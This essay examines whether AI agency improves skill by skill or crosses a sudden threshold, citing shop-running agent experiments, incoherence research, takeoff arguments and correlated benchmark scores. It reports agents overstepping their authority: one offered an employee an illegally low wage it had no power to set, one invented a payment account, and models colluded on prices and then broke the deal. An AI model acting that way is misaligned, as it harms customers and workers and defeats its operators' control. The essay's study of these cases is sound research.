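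Uneven skills don't rule out a jump either. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes for a single problem that holds back an entire system. Solving it can make whole categories of ability possible at once, which sounds much like adding a missing gear. Long-term memory is an obvious candidate. Patel agreed that if a complete solution to learning on the job appeared suddenly, its owner would win outright. He expected a partial version first, which other laboratories would soon copy and improve, and thought that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

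## Agency as a bundle of separate skills

Learning on the job is one of several skills an agent needs. Someone organising a wedding has to break the job into steps, remember what she has booked, use a phone and a spreadsheet, notice that the caterer hasn't replied, judge when to ask the couple, and avoid repeating the mistake she made with the marquee at the last wedding. People are rarely equally good at all of these. The piecemeal account treats agency as a bundle of such skills, so a system becomes more of an agent as it gains each one.

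The argument also holds that each skill improves mostly through its own training, memory system or scaffold. For instance, a web browser helps an agent compare prices but doesn't help it remember a promise. In early 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* described models that could finish coding tasks lasting several hours but were worse than almost all people at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They were similarly bad at dealing with scammers and at knowing how confident to be.

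### One shop and its failures

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent using these skills together in a single job. For about a month in 2025, the agent, which was nicknamed Claudius and ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs filled the fridge.

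Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When somebody asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It was much worse at handling money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had made up.

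Claudius could see a mistake without learning from it. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount because 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

By the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop rarely lost money in a given week. Anthropic had switched to newer models and also added a tool or rule for most of the weak skills.

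| Skill | First phase | What Anthropic added | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding suppliers | Good | A browser for comparing them | Good |
| Setting prices | Often sold at a loss | A display of what each item had cost, and a rule to check before quoting | Usually kept a profit margin |
| Handling payments | Invented an account | Payment links | Completed sales reliably |
| Refusing bad deals | Gave away discounts and goods | Stricter prompts, and a second agent as chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts, but three times as many refunds |

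Anthropic found that making Claudius follow procedures was among the most effective changes. The chief executive, an agent running on the same model as Claudius, helped much less. It approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The agents also still had trouble judging when to ask for help. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was illegally low. Both agents were ready to agree to a fixed-price contract for onions until someone told them that a 1958 law bans such deals.

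This is roughly what the piecemeal account predicts, since specific additions seem to have fixed specific failures. But Anthropic changed both the models and the tools over the same period, and the customers grew tired of haggling, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Nobody trained a model specifically for shopkeeping, so any improvement from the newer models came from more general training, which fits the generalist view better.

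### Scores for separate skills

Many agent tests produce only one overall score. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. The record has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month. A bank balance can't show which skills improved, but Andon Labs observes that the best models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and to get good prices from suppliers.

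Tests that score abilities separately suggest that the components of agency improve at different times. In the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 reasoned far better than GPT-4 but was no better at storing memories. An agent built on GPT-5 could therefore plan much better than one built on GPT-4 and still learn nothing lasting from its work.

A scaffold can supply some of the missing memory. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with an OpenAI scaffold that improved its memory. The model itself did not change, which suggests that memory is a separate part of agency. Memory also looks rather like a missing part that limited the model's other skills, though this is only one test.

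Forrester, a consultancy, also judged three of Astra's skills separately. It rated tool-building highest, because Astra wrote its own software libraries during the games without being told to. It gave learning a bare pass, because Astra lost what it had learned when the run ended. It rated collaboration lowest, because current models don't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months. These ratings are opinions, not measurements, but they match the pattern in the shop.

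An agent can store a rule and be able to apply it, yet fail to look it up without prompting. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an agent that runs a San Francisco shop with human staff. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit.

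A list of separate skills is only useful if an agent's scores on them predict how well it will do at a new job. If after every failure we add another skill, such as knowing when to consult one's memory, the piecemeal account can explain any result.

The newest test of this kind suggests that a model's success at one business task is a poor guide to its success at another. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 and 77 hours for each business and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All fifteen businesses lost money. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost only $89.

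An earlier version of Astra had led the simulated vending test, where somebody else had already chosen the business. Thinking of something that strangers will buy seems to be a different skill. Still, 77 hours is very little time, and many businesses run by people lose money in their first few days. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. This caution may even have been sensible, since the score was profit, although the testers thought it owed more to pessimism than to data.

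### Competence without a lasting goal

*Goal coherence* is the degree to which a stable set of goals organises behaviour across tasks and over time. Some people have a lot of it, and arrange their jobs, friendships and savings around one ambition for decades. But an agent could be very competent and have little of it. A good freelance project manager can run a bank's office move in March and a music festival in June, and no longer care about either by August. Her skill at long tasks doesn't depend on a purpose that connects them.

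Claudius and its chief executive had trouble sticking to a goal even within one job. The chief executive set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and told Claudius to "execute with discipline". But staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

Someone who believes in an integration threshold can therefore accept that competence is a bundle of skills and still expect goal coherence to appear suddenly. Goal coherence may require long-term memory, long-range planning and some self-understanding, and barely develop until an agent has all three. If so, years of steady progress in agents that follow instructions would be poor evidence about what happens next.

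A defender of the piecemeal view can reply that goal coherence also comes in degrees. Anthropic largely stopped the late-night conversations with firmer prompts, without any change that looked like a threshold. But this shows only that people can keep an agent on task from outside, and the threshold claim is about goals an agent would keep without such help.

### The hot mess hypothesis

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. Humans, for example, are apparently the cleverest animals, yet they constantly change their minds and undermine their own plans.

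For a first test, fourteen scientists helped to draw up and rank a list of 60 organisms, well-known people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, partly by asking how well a single fixed goal explained each one's behaviour. Living creatures, organisations and AI models all came out as less coherent the smarter they were. But the scientists disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein accepted that clever behaviour may look incoherent because observers don't understand it.

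A system can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests calculating effectiveness by multiplying a system's total ability by the share of it that the system applies coherently. If ability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 80% to 40%, effectiveness rises fivefold, from 8 to 40.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

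error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10.

- A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16. All of it is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.
- A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has a squared error of 16. Its average is exactly right, so all of the error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1.
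- A model that answers 10 half the time and 14 the other half has an average of 12. Its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 4, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this formula that works with probabilities. An agent that steadily pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted result.

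They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Across these tasks, the models made less consistent errors as they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Difficulty could explain this, since hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate. This still doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency, because a model that is already confused may go on for longer.

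Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed about the same or fell as size increased, but the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving steadily towards it. This supports the idea that aim and execution are separate skills, though the task was much simpler than running a shop.

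Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency. For o4-mini, averaging 32 answers cut the variance to about 1/32 of its original value, as theory predicts. Averaging helps with exam questions, but not when an agent takes an action it can't undo, such as emailing a supplier.

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that is nearly always right scores close to 1 if its rare mistakes are random, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0. The essay also notes that larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. Replying to the essay, one of the paper's researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and said they hadn't studied whether the errors within a single attempt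 were consistent.

The criticism of the name seems right, and it limits what the study can show about goals. The finding about longer tasks is stronger, and it makes it less likely that the tested models failed because they were steadily pursuing a hidden aim. But most of the tasks had known right answers, so they gave the models little chance to show lasting goals of their own. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and someone who expects a threshold would expect incoherent behavior before it. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this, suggesting that sufficiently intelligent systems might use their intelligence to become more coherent.

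Repeating a task could help explain more recent behaviour. In a simulated contest between vending businesses, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Sol may have broken the deal to profit at its rivals' expense, or forgotten it, as Luna forgot its attendance policy. Forgetting would be a much less convincing explanation if Sol broke the agreement in nearly all of thirty repeats, especially if it kept its other promises.

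### One ability behind the list

The skills on the list might all be uses of one small core, the ability to search over plans. An agent with this ability imagines possible actions, predicts their results and chooses the best. It could break a goal into steps by searching for actions that lead to it, notice failure when a result differs from its prediction, and ask for help when it predicts that the answer would improve its plan.

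A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that a system could be better than most people at most tasks and still be unable to break a new problem into problems it has already solved. It would then get stuck on anything really new, however many other skills it had. If that is right, breaking problems down matters much more than the other skills on the list.

Several failures can also come from one defect. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. That could explain the discounts, the refunds and perhaps the onions, though the shared cause would be a habit rather than an ability to plan.

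Even an agent with a good core would need other parts. A satnav searches over routes extremely well, but it will still route you over a collapsed bridge if its map shows the bridge as intact. Similarly, an agent could be excellent at planning and fail because it had forgotten a policy or didn't know a law. Better memory greatly improved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any change to the model, which is equally consistent with a shared core and with a bundle of separate skills. Training an agent only on planning would be more informative, because if there is a shared core, the agent should also get better at noticing failure and asking for help.

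## The case for an integration threshold

People who expect an integration threshold think a shared core like this exists, or that AI lacks only one or two parts that would make its separate abilities work as one. The evidence they favour most is human evolution, where something similar seems to have happened.

### From apes to engineers

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, counts breadth as part of what intelligence means. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. His argument from evolution goes roughly like this:

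1. Human brains have nearly the same parts as chimpanzee brains. They are about four times as large, but if size had been enough, evolution would probably have got there much sooner, because it can change the size of an organ quickly.
2. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, so evolution had time for relatively few changes that build on one another.
3. Those changes helped people to make bows and outwit their neighbours. Nothing selected for algebra or programming, yet people can do both.
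4. So a modest addition to an ape's mind brought ability in a great many fields, including fields that didn't exist yet.
5. A modest addition to an AI with comparable abilities could do the same.

Yudkowsky calls human intelligence "the icing on top of the cake that is chimpanzee intelligence". He would be surprised if engineers could build chimpanzee-level intelligence but then couldn't reach human-level intelligence.

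The second premise depends on how many genetic changes could spread in the time available. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, that is about 875 generations. If each change only becomes useful once the previous one has spread, 300,000 generations allow about 340 changes in a row, and many others could spread alongside them. That is very few for building a new organ but a lot for adding one missing part. Someone who thinks like Hanson could still describe those changes as a list of parts.

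Yudkowsky also sees no sign that evolution's progress got harder as intelligence approached the human level. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so when better mental "software" makes thinking more efficient, a species can save energy by shrinking its brain. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, which suggests that better software made a larger brain more worthwhile.

The fifth premise is the weakest, because developers have built AI's abilities in a different order from evolution. Evolution produced seeing, moving and remembering long before writing, whereas language models could write a sonnet before robots could reliably clear a table. Yudkowsky considered a similar case. He would be shocked if engineers took eighty years to match *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match us, and would conclude that they had matched *Homo erectus* without building anything like it. Chess programs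 likewise beat people without being much like them. If the same is true of language models, we can infer little from our own history about how close they are to a threshold.

### Culture as the rival explanation

Hanson reads the evidence on human origins differently. According to Rohin Shah's summary of the AI Impacts interview, Hanson thinks people are unique because they can process culture, by using language and learning from others, and not because of raw intelligence or a small change in brain architecture.

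In the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account, useful know-how favoured people with bigger brains who were better at learning from others. Those people built up more know-how, which favoured bigger brains again. Without know-how inherited from others, a single person might not be much cleverer than an ape. For example, a chemist alone in the Arctic would probably freeze to death before she worked out how to build a kayak, which people there learn from each other.

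If this is right, the small change to the ape brain let people copy one another, and thousands of generations then added those abilities one at a time. That is close to the piecemeal view, except that the later skills depended on one crucial ability, copying.

Yudkowsky argues both for and against the cultural explanation. One objection is that chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years, even if brain implants passed skills directly between them. So culture needs a certain kind of brain, and it is hard to separate the contributions of the two.

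Cultural learning may well be a threshold itself. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo cites experiments suggesting that culture becomes far more useful as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner has a 90% chance of correctly copying a way to crack nuts, an average of ten people in a row, including the inventor, will know it before someone gets it wrong. At 95% the average is twenty, and at 99% it is a hundred. A group that forgets skills as fast as it invents them makes no progress, but if it copies slightly more accurately, its skills begin to accumulate. The cultural account therefore still has a threshold, but for the group rather than the individual brain.

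Language models are already partly past this threshold, since they train on much of what people have written down. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump in capability had causes peculiar to evolution. Each generation of animals learns a great deal, but that learning dies with them, and only a slight shift in the balance of inherited traits carries over. Culture gave humans a way to pass on what they learned. AI training never had this problem, because developers can save a network's weights.

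That is true of training, but agents at work still resemble Pope's animals. Claudius agreed to drop its discount codes but brought them back within days, and Astra lost what it had learned when its run ended. If agents could pass lessons to one another accurately enough for the lessons to accumulate, AI might have its own cultural takeoff.

AI might also gain less from passing on its thinking than people did, because it would be joining a world where people already write things down. In Yudkowsky's example, a thousand beings who pass on 1% of their thinking might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, but a thousand who pass on everything might not outdo a hundred million who already pass on 1%.

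He objects that the printing press seems to have done more for civilisation than speech or writing, although it came long after them. Thousands of Einsteins who could copy skills directly into one another's heads would also be far better at sharing than we are. He can believe that our ancestors crossed real thresholds, but he is very sceptical that none are left.

### What evolution was selecting for

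Christiano, whom Ngo quotes at length, accepts that the human jump was fast but denies that it tells us much about AI. He argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. Human abilities rose quickly once evolution began to favour them. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so usefulness should grow more smoothly.

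A comment on Ngo's essay, in the thread *Are there simple changes to chimps*, adds that this depends on what developers and evolution each optimise for, and doesn't require developers to be better at optimising. Culture is extremely useful, but it does little for an individual's fitness in the short run because much of the benefit goes to other people.

Ngo found Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing. He very roughly estimated a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. Researchers can overlook good ideas for a long time, as they did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*.

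Developers may also know what they want an AI to do but have no way to train for it. Ngo thought they might build general AI by training on whatever is easiest to measure and hoping that the skills generalise. Abilities they hadn't trained for could then improve suddenly, as technological ability did in our ape ancestors. This has become more of a worry since he wrote, because so much reinforcement learning now uses maths and code, where answers are easy to check.

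Ngo does give one good reason to expect smoother progress. People can cover for an AI's weaknesses, whereas a wild animal has to do everything itself. This resembles Hanson's point about software that does half a job.

### One mechanism for many tasks

Ngo's objection to Drexler's services was that many jobs need the same faculties. The same idea applies inside a single network:

1. Most difficult tasks need some of the same faculties, such as following a long argument or predicting what somebody will do.
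2. A network that learns each faculty once needs fewer weights than one that learns it again for every task.
3. Training is more likely to find solutions that need fewer weights.
4. So training on enough tasks should produce shared mechanisms, and improving one of them will improve many tasks together.

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022), gives a reason for the third premise. Weights that a solution doesn't need can take any value, so a solution that needs fewer weights has more versions that training could find.

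A hypothetical network has 1,000 weights, each with ten possible settings, and has to learn three tasks. If it uses a separate mechanism of 300 weights for each task, the remaining 100 weights can take any setting, so there are 10^100 versions of that design. If the tasks share one mechanism of 300 weights and each needs 100 more, 400 weights are free and there are 10^400 versions. A random search would therefore find the shared design 10^300 times as often.

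But training isn't a blind search, and Ivan Vendrov, commenting under Wentworth's post, thought it favours solutions with small weights, which needn't be simple. He said that if the argument were right, developers should be able to shrink GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice they could only roughly halve such models before performance fell dramatically. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the weights to spare would already be a lot. The freedom to change weights may also be spread across combinations of them, he added, in which case developers couldn't use it to delete individual weights.

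Evolution was under more pressure than AI training is to reuse the same faculties across tasks, because the plan for a whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome. A model with hundreds of billions of weights has room to learn the same thing several times. Even if training does produce shared faculties, they could improve a little every month. This argument supports expecting a general system rather than a collection of separate skills, but it doesn't show on its own that generality would arrive in a sudden jump.

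Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, suggested a pressure towards generality that doesn't depend on using fewer weights. An agent acting in the world keeps meeting situations whose answers it couldn't have memorised. If failure is fatal, only agents that can work out new answers survive.

### Search that works for any goal

Wentworth's main example of this ability is a man called Benito. Over a couple of years, Benito had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, deal with neighbours' complaints about a party, and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. Wentworth thinks people can do such varied jobs partly because they have *general-purpose search*, a process that takes in almost any goal and returns a plan for it.

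He means that people start from the tightest constraint and fill in the details later, rather than dreaming up hundreds of complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. Suppose someone is planning a trip to the supermarket. Her calendar is nearly full, so she looks at that first. There are a dozen shops, so the choice of shop can wait. She is buying frozen food and will have to go straight home afterwards, so she leans towards going at the end of the day.

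Much of the guidance comes from simplified versions of the problem, such as one in which only time matters. The resulting rules of thumb depend more on her surroundings than on her goal. For example, a full calendar limits a visit to the dentist just as much as a trip to the shops.

With Ruthenis's addition, the case for a threshold is:

1. People can plan for almost any goal, including goals they have never had before.
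2. They do this with one method, which turns a goal into constraints and smaller problems.
3. Training on varied and unfamiliar tasks rewards this method, because memorised answers don't help.
4. A system that has the method can pursue a new goal as soon as somebody states it.
5. So once the method works well, a system could become an agent in many kinds of task at about the same time.

The best reply uses Wentworth's own claim that rules of thumb carry over from one goal to another but not from one setting to another. Someone who knows Lisbon well can plan a dental appointment or a surprise party there. In Lagos she would be just as good at planning but would first have to learn about the traffic. Leon Lang made the related point in the comments that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction unless you already know which features of the problem matter. A general planner may therefore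 need to learn each field separately, and the piecemeal view says that this learning is most of the work.

Shah doubted that AI systems would contain a distinct search process. Systems trained by reinforcement learning looked to him like "a grab bag of heuristics". He expected the heuristics to become more and more general without dividing neatly into a goal, a model of the world and a search. Planning would then broaden gradually. But he also thought that if general AI arrived within twenty years using roughly current techniques, there was a 70% chance that it would be something like a learned optimiser, because optimising is useful for so many tasks.

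Vendrov had argued against expecting learned search, and Wentworth's post moved him substantially towards expecting it. He thought the pressure towards search would be stronger in networks that feed their results back into themselves, which the transformers of 2022 did not do. Models that write out their reasoning and read it back now do something similar, so the lack of feedback is a weaker reason to doubt that they will learn search.

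### A simple core that nobody has found

The boldest argument is Steven Byrnes's in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models don't have.

1. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm. It has about 100 million similar units, and it learns to see, speak and reason.
2. The algorithm is simple enough to fit in the genome.
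3. The same brain design, without modification, invented farming, science and rockets.
4. Language models work differently, and developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and research.
5. So a far more efficient kind of AI is waiting for somebody to discover it, and once it does anything impressive, very little work will separate it from superintelligence.

Byrnes uses "very little" to mean perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, taking two years at most. *AI 2027*, by contrast, forecasts that language models will need millions of person-years to cross the same gap. Byrnes guesses that training such a system to human level would take about one gaming graphics chip and a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022.

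Byrnes thinks that neither people nor AI will need to do research and development for every new use of AI. Many economists expect people to do this work, and many AI researchers expect AI to take it over. A woman can likewise learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, without anyone redesigning her brain.

He expects little warning because his imagined system would have to learn from scratch, while language models get their knowledge easily by imitating text. His system would therefore look useless for a long time beside existing AI. To show the difference, he points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy. A language model that had never seen grammatical text wouldn't invent grammar.

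One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook such a profitable breakthrough for long, but says it does happen, as with suitcases, which could have had wheels many years before they did. He also expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like programming software, which is harder to believe after AI's recent progress in mathematics. AI might even find the next kind of AI, though Byrnes wasn't sure he would care, because he worries about what happens afterwards.

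The best reply is a long comment under Byrnes's essay, in which the commenter observes that a simple idea can take years to make work. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but getting them this far took many years of research. The first versions of Byrnes's algorithm would probably be inefficient as well, so developers would run them on huge clusters, combine them with language models and train them on human examples. The commenter expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

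Byrnes compares his imagined system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games and needed little extra work to go from a skilled human level to far beyond it. The commenter estimates that in Go, each tenfold increase in computing power added two to four standard deviations of human skill. Going from two standard deviations above the average player to 7.5, well beyond the best, would then take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. But the commenter expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when AI is matching top human experts. At that rate, the same gain would take about 38,000 times as much computing power.

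Byrnes challenges people who expect gradual progress to say what would slow it down. Something would have to stop the new AI from becoming superintelligent without stopping it from being impressive, and he can't think of anything that would. The commenter suggests efficiency, since going from a thousand times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient could take a while.

In a footnote, Byrnes mentions that there might instead be 10,000 separate obstacles. This is more or less Hanson's view, and Byrnes answers it only by referring back to the simple core. So the challenge doesn't independently support the core. The cortex makes the core plausible, but Byrnes says that nobody knows how the cortex works, and the commenter thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model.

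### A few shared factors

Shah makes a milder version of the argument that doesn't depend on an undiscovered algorithm. He thinks that people can learn so many tasks so quickly because of a few underlying factors, such as the ability to process culture, and that almost every task requires near-human levels of these factors. He expects AI to "suddenly" start beating people at many tasks once it gets close to those levels.

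Suppose a factor runs from 0 to 100 and rises by five points a year, and that a thousand jobs each need a score between 90 and 100. For the first eighteen years, AI can't do any of the jobs. Two years later it can do all of them, even though the factor rose at the same rate throughout. Shah dislikes measuring progress by the number of tasks at which AI is superhuman because, as in this example, the count hardly moves until AI is nearly at the human level.

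AI's uneven record so far is the main evidence against Shah's view. If almost all tasks needed near-human levels of the same few factors, a system that still lacked one of them shouldn't have been able to solve Olympiad problems. Shah could reply with the narrower but more believable claim that mathematics is unusual because training data and checkable answers are plentiful, and that most of the remaining jobs require the same missing factor, perhaps the ability to keep learning.

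### A sauce or a gear

The arguments need different things to be true, and they don't all depend on skills being connected.

| Argument | What it needs | If most skills turn out to be separate |
|---|---|---|
| Human precedent | A missing gear, possibly cultural learning | Survives |
| One mechanism for many tasks | Shared faculties, but no new discovery | Fails |
| General-purpose search | A missing gear | Survives in a weaker form |
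| Simple core | A secret sauce | Survives if the separate skills are those of current AI |
| A few shared factors | Shared factors, but no new discovery | Mostly fails |

The human precedent still supports a threshold, because apes could have had hundreds of separate skills and still lacked a good way to copy new ones. A general planner could also use separate skills, as a builder hires a plumber and an electrician without knowing either trade, but it would get stuck whenever a skill it needed was missing.

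Byrnes already thinks language models lack the core, so proof that they are collections of separate skills would not count against his view. He would have to reconsider if neuroscientists found that the cortex itself was a patchwork of specialised circuits. Evidence of separate skills in current models would weaken the two arguments in which no new discovery is needed much more, because they are about abilities that training should already be producing.

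## What correlated test scores show

If most tasks depend on a few shared abilities, a model that does well on one test should tend to do well on others. AI models follow this pattern even more strongly than people do. Models with high marks in maths usually get high marks in law and coding too. But a collection of separate skills could produce very similar scores, so the pattern is weaker evidence for the generalist view than it looks.

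### How to find a general factor

*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if there is no such pattern, and negative if people who do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at spatial puzzles. Spearman explained this with a single general intelligence, which he called *g*.

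A *general factor* is the statistical version of this idea, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests. One way to look for it is *principal component analysis*, which gives each test a weight and adds up the weighted scores. It chooses the weights so that the total, called the first component, captures as much as possible of the differences between test-takers. Each later component captures as much as possible of the differences that remain.

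The essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) applies the method to ten measurements of different car models. Two components capture 83% of the variation. The first rises with weight, length, price and horsepower and falls with fuel economy, so it is roughly the car's size. The second separates sports cars from minivans. Size summarizes a car well, but an engineer can't get a stronger engine and another seat just by increasing the size, because each needs its own design work.

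If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

If four tests are uncorrelated, the first principal component explains 25% of the variance in scores, because all four components explain equal shares. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 62.5% of the variance with four tests and about 51% with forty. A first component that explains half the variance is therefore much stronger evidence that scores are correlated in a study with forty tests than in one with four.

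### The scores

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compares the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, including arithmetic, history and medical knowledge. These models remained after near-duplicates were removed from a set of 3,862 from a public leaderboard. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

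Part of the difference comes from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, which makes scores more reliable, and a model doesn't get tired halfway through. On the six shortest tests the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac also accept that their tests were more alike than those in a full human intelligence test. Nine of the twelve came from a single collection of exams, and none covered spatial ability.

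More varied tests give a similar result. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. That small gap is harder to reconcile with the piecemeal view than the high overall correlation is, because the view implies that two maths tests should have much more in common than a maths test and a coding test.

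In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variance, and all its large weights are positive. The second component is only just distinguishable from what random data would produce. It gives positive weights to tests of agents and negative weights to vision and very hard maths. The analyst had no simple name for this combination until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

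A single number for each model is therefore a good summary of its scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used one to predict results on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%, which is 50% when capability equals difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and an α of 2, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 89%. On real benchmarks with plenty of data, the formula accounted for more than 70% of the variation in scores, on average.

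### A factor that may be weakening

The general factor may be getting weaker. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) grouped models by release date and analysed the same four tests in each period, which covered general knowledge, primary-school arithmetic, competition maths and coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
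| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the first component peaked while every laboratory was following the same recipe of bigger models and more data, then shrank as they began to specialise, for instance in models that reason at length before they answer. This is plausible, but the last figure comes from only four models. Krakauer also shuffled the scores to see what chance alone would produce. With seven models, about one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64% or more, and this would happen more often with four. No second component in the study passed this test.

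Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores on five tests. Most of the correlations that remained were negative, averaging −0.24, which he takes as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the five tests had almost equal weights in the component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is better than expected on one test must be worse than expected on others. The average correlation would then be about −0.25 even without any trade-offs.

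Competition maths still correlated with PhD-level science at 0.59, and primary-school arithmetic with coding at 0.53. These correlations suggest two narrower groups of skills beneath the general factor, though the analysis included only 19 models.

### What raises the correlations

Release dates are the most obvious problem. Some benchmarks have results for models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank those models in much the same order, with the oldest failing and the newest doing well. When Krakauer subtracted the general improvement over time from the five tests, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So release dates account for some of the general factor, but most of it remains.

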